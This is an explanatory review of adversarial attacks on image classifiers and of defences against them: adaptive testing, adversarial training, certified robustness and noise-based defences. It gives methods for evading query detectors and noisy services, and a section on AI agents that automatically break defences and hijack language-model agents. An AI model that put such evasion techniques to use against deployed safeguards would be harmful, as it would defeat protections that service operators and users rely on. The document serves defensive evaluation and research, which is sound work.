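- attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget don't always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
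- a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) applies all five checks to one model. Accuracy fell as expected, from 43.65% at a budget of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. But the black-box check used only a transfer attack, and the random search tried 100 points per image, while Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. These two checks are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that its method does not cause obfuscated gradients.

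When a defence is tested against a query attack, the attack's success rate should rise with the query budget as well as the perturbation budget, because an attacker can always keep the best image found so far. If the success rate falls when the attacker gets more queries, the results probably come from separate runs or the attack has a fault.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that every attack should succeed when the perturbation is unlimited, since it can at least replace the picture with one from another class. One of the thirteen defences reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image the same plain grey. No ten-class model could really have been that accurate, so the attack must have been failing. A decision-based attack usually passes this check trivially, because it starts from a picture that the model already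 assigns to another class. Plotting the distance from the original against the number of queries is more useful. If the distance never shrinks, the tester should rerun the attack with the defence switched off to check that the attack works at all.

The attacker must also tune the attack to the defence, because the failure of an attack with its published settings is little evidence that the defence works. If a service adds noise to its answers, for example, HopSkipJump may need to sample points farther apart or repeat its queries. If a service looks for similar queries, the attacker can rotate or shift the images to hide the similarity.

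Finally, the defence has to stay on throughout the attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. Its developers built adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and only then compressed them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together and had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. In a query attack, every query has to go through the defence, including those in binary searches. If a detector's memory would carry over from one attacked image to the next in the real service, it should also do so in the test.

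### An attacker and a defender that both learn

Even a well-designed adaptive attack may have poor settings. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Ilias Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose the settings. The attacker earned rewards for bringing an image closer to the original. The defender earned them for catching attack queries and was penalised for flagging legitimate ones.

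The experiments used two attacks, HopSkipJump and BAGS. For HopSkipJump, the attacker learned to control the distance of the sampled points, the number of queries per estimate and the step size. BAGS is a random-search attack with four adjustable settings. In the harder scenarios, the attacker could also transform the images to hide the similarity between queries. The attacker saw only labels and did not know whether the service had a defence.

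The defender kept a record of suspicious queries. A second neural network mapped each image to a point so that similar images lay close together, even after noise or rotation. If a new query fell within a given radius of the latest suspicious one, the service returned its second most likely label instead of the first. This is called an active defence because it changes how the system responds during an attack. The basic version kept the radius fixed, while the learning version adjusted it as queries arrived.

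The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for a model without adversarial training. All the attacks were targeted, and an attack counted as successful if it found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 3 or less from the original image within 5,000 queries.

| Attacker | Active defence | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
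| Published settings | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Published settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |

BAGS failed 95% of the time with its published settings against a model with no active defence. Tuning alone raised its success rate to 100%, so results from an untuned attack can be misleading. The learning attacker got past the fixed defence most of the time, even though that defence had looked excellent against both standard attacks. This is the evidence that active defences are insufficient on their own. Defences that also learned did much better, though HopSkipJump still succeeded 36% of the time in the attacker's best case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

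The paper also argues that active defences are necessary. If a model always returns its real prediction, HopSkipJump can complete each of its steps and close in on the decision boundary, so the defender has to return something else when a query is part of an attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training alone left HopSkipJump's success rate at 100%.

The case for necessity is weaker than the case for insufficiency. It holds only if an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, so it doesn't apply to an input whose certified radius covers that budget. The limit of 3 was also generous, enough to change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 14/255. Adversarial training raised the average distance HopSkipJump reached from 0.41 to 0.75, so a stricter limit might have shown a benefit. On MNIST, adversarial training cut the attack's success from 73% to 30%.

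Each figure comes from 100 test attacks on small images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The 5,000 queries cover only the test attack, not the practice the attacker needed beforehand, which a real service might notice. On the other hand, the learned defence was partly specific to the attacks it was trained against. The HopSkipJump version of OARS, an existing adaptive attack, succeeded against it 50% of the time. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 5%, but a vendor can't retrain against an attack it doesn't know about.

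### AI agents that write attacks

The learning attacker could adjust only the settings that the researchers gave it. In a shorter workshop paper, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues call these settings "knobs" and describe inventing new ones as "a faculty strictly human so far". In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had made the stronger claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

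AI agents have since begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's code and must produce altered images within a fixed perturbation budget. It first gets the model running, then makes it possible to compute gradients, then tries a one-step attack and finally a many-step one. The agent breaks a defence if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half the original level.

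The best single agent in the first version of the study, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations. It got 31 of them running and obtained gradients for 22, so most of its failures came before it attempted an attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. These failures don't show whether the defences are robust. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

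In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

These scores date from mid-2025, and agents can probably do more now. By July 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos model to find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, including a weakened version of the AES cipher. That work still needed human persistence. In the prompts that Willison (2026) quotes, researchers tell the model to keep trying and not to switch to other targets.

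Newer work on language models also supports testing defences against adaptive attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote and tested attack algorithms until these beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such a search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined automated attacks with human testers to break language-model defences. The attacker in *SIR* (2026) learns from refusals, which are similar to the feedback a decision-based attacker gets. Against AI agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, SIR succeeded on 28% of tasks, compared with at most 14% for earlier adaptive attacks and 0% for a fixed attack.

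None of these studies had agents write label-only attacks on image services. But the best agent in the first AutoAdvExBench study failed most often at getting a defence's code to run, which someone querying a live service doesn't have to do. The claim that only people can design adaptive attacks no longer holds. Tramèr and colleagues also warned that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, and that is still true. Vendors should have agents attack their defences, which they can now do cheaply, but the agents' failure would not show that a defence can withstand other attacks.

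### Is full knowledge a fair assumption?

Vendors can object that real attackers rarely know how a defence works, and secrecy does sometimes help. Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, but they note that it may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds them. For many online services, it is also unrealistic to assume that the attacker has full access to the weights, and a model that fails against such an attacker might still resist a label-only attacker with 200 queries.

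An adaptive test doesn't require full access, because attackers can learn about a defence by using it. The learning attacker in *The Adaptive Arms Race* was never told that a defence existed, and still beat the fixed one in 85% to 93% of tests. Some secrets are also easier to replace than others. After a leak, a vendor can change a random key much faster than it can redesign a detector. The fairest test therefore gives the attacker the design and withholds only what the vendor can realistically protect and replace. Results that depend on more secrecy can still be useful if the vendor says what the attacker didn't know.

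### When can testing stop?

Another objection is that adaptive testing never ends, since someone can always try one more attack. A three-week competition run by the company Gray Swan supports this. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at a roughly constant rate throughout.

Testers can still have good reasons to stop looking for stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues stopped with the detector-based defence whose accuracy fell to 37%. Both the defence and their attack were simple, which left few places for a hidden fault, and running the attack for twice as many steps with ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They thought further large gains were unlikely, though not impossible.

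The query budget also limits what an attacker can practically do to a deployed service, so a vendor doesn't need to show that no attack will ever work. It can report the success rate that a named team, knowing the design, reached using a stated amount of time and number of queries. Other teams can then check the claim. Confidence in a defence grows when independent teams keep attacking it and its measured robustness hardly changes. Adversarial training passed an early test of this kind in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and the model kept 47% accuracy.

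## Can the model itself be made robust?

Developers can make a model harder to fool mainly through adversarial training, which held up in that early test, and certified defences, which come with a proof like the one for the four-pixel classifier. Both can protect a model even when the vendor never receives the attacker's queries.

### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model has little confidence in the correct label. In adversarial training, the developer reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead of on the image itself:

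min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, ε for the perturbation budget and L for the loss. The average is over all training images. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits both this min-max formulation and the usual CIFAR-10 test at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 to Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

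The four-pixel classifier can illustrate one training step. It multiplies the pixels by weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results. The original image scores 0.05, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat". Suppose the budget allows each pixel to change by up to 0.02.

1. **Find the worst change (the max).** Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.02 and brightening the other two gives (0.58, 0.52, 0.38, 0.47). The score falls to −0.03, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 73% to 35%.
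2. **Adjust the weights (the min).** The loss on this altered image falls fastest if each weight rises in proportion to the altered pixel's value. Adding 0.05 times each value gives weights of about 1.029, −0.974, 1.019 and −0.977.

The original image now scores about 0.099. A change of 0.02 per pixel can lower that by at most 0.08, so the label stays "cat". The step has also made the classifier more likely to label any bright image "cat". Altered dog images push the weights the other way, so the final weights are a compromise between the two.

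Finding the exact worst change is impractical in a deep network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a better search might find an image with a higher loss.

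The search also makes training take much more computation. With ten search steps per image, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

### The best results and their cost in accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened models by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each test. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images.

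| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Under the L-infinity limits, AutoAttack failed on about four-fifths of the images that the top CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on the leaderboard had labelled correctly, even though the attack has full access to each model. However, the ImageNet limit is only half the CIFAR-10 limit. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

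The last column overstates how much hardening reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures and much more training data. Bunzel also compared models with the same or a closely related architecture. In that comparison, the hardened models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because the ordinary ImageNet models used their original training recipes rather than later, improved ones.

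For a service that labels a million images a day, losing 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images would mean 85,000 more errors a day, even if nobody attacked it.

### Label-only attacks on hardened models

Liu and colleagues ran their label-only attacks on both adversarially trained and ordinary networks. The figures below are success rates for untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, on 200 images per test.

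| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hardened | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 49.5% | 4.5% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| RayS | 93.5% | 20.5% | 89.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA | 97% | 20% | 93.5% | 45% |
| DPAttack (better of two versions) | 98% | 22.5% | 97.5% | 50.5% |

Hardening cut the best attack's success by about three-quarters on CIFAR-10 and by nearly half on ImageNet. Some of the difference may come from architecture, because the hardened networks were WideResNets and the ordinary ones were ResNets. Improvements in attack methods also mattered less on the hardened networks, where DPAttack beat RayS by only four images out of 200 on CIFAR-10 and by 12 on ImageNet.

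The ImageNet test was harder than the one the model had trained for. Its developers had used a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and the attackers were allowed 0.05. Liu and colleagues also varied the attackers' budget on this model:

| L-infinity budget | DPAttack's success rate | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 28% | 92 |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 73 |
| 0.08 | 73.5% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 87% | 26 |

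Adversarial training therefore moved most of the adversarial examples farther away without removing them. A change of 0.10, about 26/255, is often visible, but some attackers can accept that. The changes that got past the commercial sexual-imagery detector described in the first section had a median size of 32/255.

Hardening raised the number of queries much less. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the same version of DPAttack needed a median of 73 queries per success on the hardened network and 44 on the ordinary ResNet-50. These medians leave out the failed attacks, which used all the queries they were allowed. But more queries may not have made those attacks succeed, because ADBA and DPAttack had the same success rates on the hardened network with 500 queries as with 1,000. Unless the 500-query and 1,000-query results came from the same runs, hardening mainly forced the attacker to change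 the image more.

The hardened ImageNet model came from a software library published in 2019, and the current RobustBench leaders would probably resist these attacks better.

### Certifying an answer with noise

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a guarantee that adversarial training can't give. It turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every number in each copy.
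2. Classify every copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.
4. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, certify an L2 radius of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

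With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16 (0.5 × 2.33) when p = 0.99 and about 0.64 (0.5 × 1.28) when p = 0.90. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives the theorem behind this formula, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019.

The formula follows from the shape of the noise. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Suppose the model labels 90% of the copies "cat". To change the majority, the attacker has to move the cloud until half of it is on the "dog" side of the boundary. The easiest case for the attacker is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with every "dog" copy beyond it. That boundary would be 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker would have to move the image by 1.28σ, or 0.64. With any other arrangement, the distance would be at least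 as long.

The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, so its certificate is exact. With σ = 0.02, it labels 89.4% of the noisy copies "cat", and the formula gives a radius of 0.025, which is the true L2 distance from the original image to the boundary. In a network with a curved boundary, the true distance is usually longer than the certified radius.

*RRISE* (2026) describes the guarantee as holding for any perturbation within the radius, whatever its source, because the proof covers every image there. The attacker's search method and number of queries therefore do not affect the guarantee. A service that adds noise but has no certificate lacks this protection.

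A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate for the wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### The limits of smoothing

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate p. They then calculate the radius from a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same settings on CIFAR-10, and its smoothed classifier abstains if the bound is below one half.

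Using a lower bound on the agreement rate instead of the observed rate shrinks the certified radius. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.9865, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.11 instead of 1.16. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius is only 1.60. If all of 100,000 copies agreed, it would be 1.91. A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

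The live service can also make errors because it takes its vote over a limited number of copies. Hedayatnia and colleagues' prediction method abstains when the vote is too close, but at the 0.1% setting, up to one answer in 1,000 could still differ from the true majority label. The vote is closest near the edge of the certified region. An attacker who sent thousands of queries there might get a few wrong answers by luck, and one could be enough to get a picture past a filter that checks each upload once. The guarantee against unlimited queries therefore strictly applies only to the true majority label, not to every answer the service returns.

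Smoothing also needs a lot of computing power. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 model runs each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. A live answer needs fewer copies than a certificate, but a vote of only 100 copies still takes 100 times as much computation as running the model once.

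A certificate also covers only one norm. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that its L2 certificate doesn't cover all L-infinity attacks with the same numerical limit. The difference is large for photographs. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 produces a change with an L2 size of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. An L2 radius of 1 guarantees protection against an L-infinity change of only 0.0026, about two-thirds of one brightness step. Today's certificates therefore don't rule out the attacks that DPAttack and RayS carry out at a budget of 0.05.

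Other methods certify robustness under other norms. CROWN-IBP, which the canaries paper also tests, gives an L-infinity certificate by bounding every value inside the network when each pixel may change by up to ε, but the developer has to train the network for it.

### Certificates without sampling

Another approach limits how quickly the model's scores can change. If changing the input by a distance r can change a score by at most L × r, L is a Lipschitz constant of that score. The four-pixel score has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 2, so an image that scores 0.05 is at least 0.05/2 = 0.025 from the boundary, the same radius that smoothing gave.

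For a network with many labels, Brau and colleagues give the L2 radius as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

One ordinary run of the model gives the top two scores, so the certificate needs no noise and has no statistical error rate. However, it is hard to build an accurate network with a small, known L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit on L, but in an ordinary network this limit is usually too large for the certificates to be useful. Developers therefore build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, and train the network to keep its top two scores far apart.

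*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so LipNeXt mixes information across the image by shifting parts of it sideways, up and down. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, so a vendor that relies on transformers can't simply add this guarantee.

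### How much can developers certify?

Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothing results and the LipNeXt results are among the best of 2025 and 2026. Smoothing normally works badly with an off-the-shelf classifier because the noise ruins its accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to remove noise. The cleaning is imperfect, so they also improve this certified defence with what is in effect adversarial training. They look for noise that leads to especially misleading cleaned images and train the classifier on those images.

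| Defence | Images | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 0.25 | 69.6% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 79% | 0.5 | 74% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 79% | 1.0 | 64% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 68% | 3.0 | 29% |
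| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 41% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet, at 64% to LipNeXt's 22.4%. Its ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so the 64% could easily be nine points too high or too low, but that wouldn't close the gap. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt keeps much more clean accuracy. That comparison is uneven, though, because LipNeXt had 512 million parameters and extra synthetic training images, while the smoothing test used ResNet-110, a much smaller network.

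Both defences lose accuracy as the radius grows. At σ = 0.5, a vote of 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.60, so the ImageNet results at larger radii needed σ = 1.0, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 68%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for a radius of 1, whose clean accuracy was 16 points lower.

Certified accuracy is also well below the accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the RobustBench leader keeps 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8%. These are different models, so the figures aren't upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. A vendor can choose between a model that known attacks rarely fool and one with a lower score that no future attack can reduce, apart from the small statistical error.

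### Changes that norms don't capture

A common objection to this work is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small under a norm. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that researchers use norms as a stand-in for what people can notice, which is hard to define mathematically. A change with a small enough norm is imperceptible, but some changes with large norms also go unnoticed.

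For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference a viewer would see, but it may greatly change the values along every sharp edge. In the four-pixel image, moving each value one place to the right and the last value to the front gives (0.45, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40). The score falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and the label changes to "dog". The largest change to a pixel is 0.15, twelve times the certified L-infinity radius of 0.0125, so the certificate offers no protection against this shift.

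Many attackers don't need to hide their changes, as with the masks, cropped phishing pages and padded malware described in the first section. Hedayatnia and colleagues note that adversarial training often fails to generalise beyond the kind of change used in training, so a model hardened against small pixel changes may still be easy to fool with changes like these.

Norm-based tests are still useful, although the objection is right that a good score under one norm doesn't make a service secure. Many of the automated attacks in this field search for exactly the small changes these tests cover. A bad score also matters when attackers have more freedom, because if a change of 4/255 can fool a model, anyone who can make larger changes can fool it too.

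The right budget depends on how much change to the image the attacker can accept. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind visible noise, so a test at 8/255 would be too lenient. Training against larger changes could help, but it would probably reduce clean accuracy further, and it still wouldn't protect against cropping or a mask.

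## Does hiding scores or adding randomness stop the attack?

A vendor can also change what an attacker learns from the model's answers without retraining the model. It can withhold or distort the confidence scores, or add random noise that makes the labels unreliable near the decision boundary. Several papers report that noise cuts the success of label-only attacks from nearly 100% to below 10%, but researchers designed most of those attacks for services that always give the same answer to the same input.

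### Why distorting scores doesn't affect a label-only attack

For any model, a defence that alters the scores but never changes the top label has no effect on a label-only attack. The attacker's first query returns the label that the undefended model would have given. The attack uses that label to choose its second query, so that query and its label are also the same, as are all later ones. The attack therefore ends with the same adversarial example after the same number of queries.

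An attacker who receives distorted scores can ignore them and use only the labels. Distorting scores therefore can't make a service safer than returning labels alone would. It is useful only to a vendor whose customers need some kind of score.

Withholding scores takes information away from the attacker, but this matters less than it used to. In tests by Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), Square Attack, a leading score-based attack, fooled a ResNet-50 on every image, using 74 queries on average. DPAttack, which sees only labels, used a median of 44 queries in its successful attacks on a ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget. *Random Logit Scaling*, the paper that reports the Square Attack tests, focuses on score-based attacks partly because label-only attacks need thousands of queries, which was true of HopSkipJump but not of DPAttack. Hiding scores may still be a real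 obstacle to targeted attacks, which still need many queries with labels alone.

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, found that rounding the scores, a cruder defense, didn't stop score-based attacks. One attack on a handwritten-digit model succeeded 94.5% of the time whether the scores had 32 bits or two. Two bits allow only four different scores, which should hide nearly all the small changes that such an attack measures, so this result needs replication.

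### Recent defences that distort scores

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the model's raw scores by the same random positive number before converting them to percentages. In the four-pixel example, darkening the first pixel by 0.04 lowered the confidence in "cat" from 73% to 55%. If the multiplier is 0.5 for the first query and 3 for the second, the attacker sees the label "cat" both times, with a confidence of 62% and then 65%, and wrongly concludes that darkening the pixel raised the confidence.

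A defence using multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 cut Square Attack's success on ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues state that it is not effective against decision-based attacks.

Dashed Line Defense (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) changes the reported gap between the top two scores. As the true gap shrinks, the reported gap jumps between a falling line and a rising one, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. On WideResNet-50, the defence raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1.6% to 72.3%. Fu and colleagues write that it "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks.

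Even the score-based result may overstate the defence's strength. Fu and colleagues tried four attack tactics, and the most successful cut the defended model's accuracy to 60.9%. The same tactic cut the undefended model's accuracy only to 58.1%, whereas ordinary Square Attack cut it to 1.6%. The tactic was therefore weak even against an undefended model, and a better one might lower the defended model's accuracy much further.

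Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) propose the Gradient Confusion Defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. It uses no randomness, so an attacker can't average it away. It sets the reported scores so that the slope an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. It also limits the total distortion and keeps the top label, so accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fall. Javeri and colleagues claim better robustness than earlier defences, but only against score-based attacks, which they call harder to defend against than label-only ones. Label-only attacks are harder for this defence to stop, however, because they rely only on the label, which it never changes.

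An experiment with an older defence of this type, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, supports the argument. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) tested it against SignFlip, a label-only attack that flips the signs of random parts of the change made to the image. Under this attack, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 kept 20.4% accuracy with the defence and 20.5% without it.

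That defence also failed against adapted score-based attacks. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both had the attacker reverse direction after getting stuck, which raised the success rate from 46% to 81% in Dashtbani et al.'s test.

### Noise that can change the label

To hinder a label-only attacker, a defence must sometimes return a different label. The simplest way is to add fresh random noise to every input before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) call this Small Noise Defense in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed Random Noise Defense the same year, and it works the same way.

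The noise affects attackers more than ordinary users because attackers send many queries close to the boundary. If the four-pixel classifier adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel, the score s varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. The original image, with s = 0.05, then gets the wrong label 0.6% of the time, while an image with s = 0.005 gets the wrong label 40% of the time.

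Byun and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.01 changed the label on 2% of queries with ordinary images and on an average of about 26% of queries across four label-only attack methods.

One wrong label can ruin a binary search, because the search then continues in the wrong half of the line. If 5% of labels are wrong, a ten-step search gets at least one wrong label 40% of the time. An error in an early step can leave the attack too far from the boundary to estimate its normal direction.

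Nguyen and colleagues instead add the noise to the outputs of one or more hidden layers. Their analysis suggests choosing layers where a small change in the output greatly changes the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels.

The Boundary Defense of Aithal and Li (2022) adds noise to the scores only when the highest one is below a threshold, then returns the label with the highest noisy score. Ordinary images seldom fall below the threshold, so the noise can be much stronger than if it were added to every query.

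### Results against standard attacks

Byun and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 5 and 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 cut HopSkipJump's success from 99.6% to 8.4% and Sign-OPT's from 88% to 7.2%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SignFlip on CIFAR-10 with stronger noise:

| Network | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
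|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 97.7% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Input | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Hidden layers | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| VGG19 | None | 96.3% | 6.4% |
| VGG19 | Input | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| VGG19 | Hidden layers | 93.5% | 76.5% |

Noise in the hidden layers usually did better than input noise against the score-based attacks in the same paper, but it did worse here.

Boundary Defense had the most striking results. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.3, it cut the success rate of four targeted label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, from at least 90% to 0% and reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

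These figures show that the standard attacks break down, but not that adversarial examples are out of reach. Aithal and Li counted a targeted attack as successful if its final image got the target label, however far that image was from the original. The attacker begins with an image that has that label, so an attack that simply returned its starting image would score 100%. A result of 0% means that the attack always lost the label it started with. Sign-OPT also broke down in Byun and colleagues' test, where the average distance of its images from the original grew from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000. Without the defence, it fell from 9.7 to 2.4.

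The threshold in Boundary Defense may also leave a gap. The highest score can fall below 30% only if the scores are spread over at least four labels. At a boundary where two labels have 45% each, the service would add no noise, so an attacker who could find such a boundary would get reliable answers. In a filter with two labels, the highest score is never below 50%, so the threshold would have to be above 50%.

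Aithal and Li ran what they call adaptive tests, but these changed only the query budget and the attack's step size. They didn't repeat queries to average out the noise, which is the obvious way to counter it.

### An attack designed for noisy answers

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) designed *PopSkipJump*, a version of HopSkipJump for services with random answers. It changes the attack in three ways:

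1. **A search that allows for errors.** Instead of discarding half the line after each answer, the attack keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary. It also estimates how noisy the labels are and how gradually they change across the boundary. Each new query goes to the point that should be most informative.
2. **An adjustable number of samples.** The attack uses the measured noise to calculate how many queries it needs to estimate the normal direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. The search stops when further searching would save fewer queries in this step than it uses.
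3. **Samples taken farther apart.** The attack samples points hundreds of times farther from the boundary point than HopSkipJump does, because the labels there are more reliable. Tests on models without noise found that this made little difference to the results.

On MNIST, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original, divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Lower values are better for the attacker.

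| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Replacing 5% of labels nearly quadrupled HopSkipJump's median distance but did not affect PopSkipJump's. At that noise level, sending each HopSkipJump query three times and taking the majority label recovered most of the loss, but used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

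Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested Gaussian input noise, random cropping and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same model without randomness. They conclude that randomised defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

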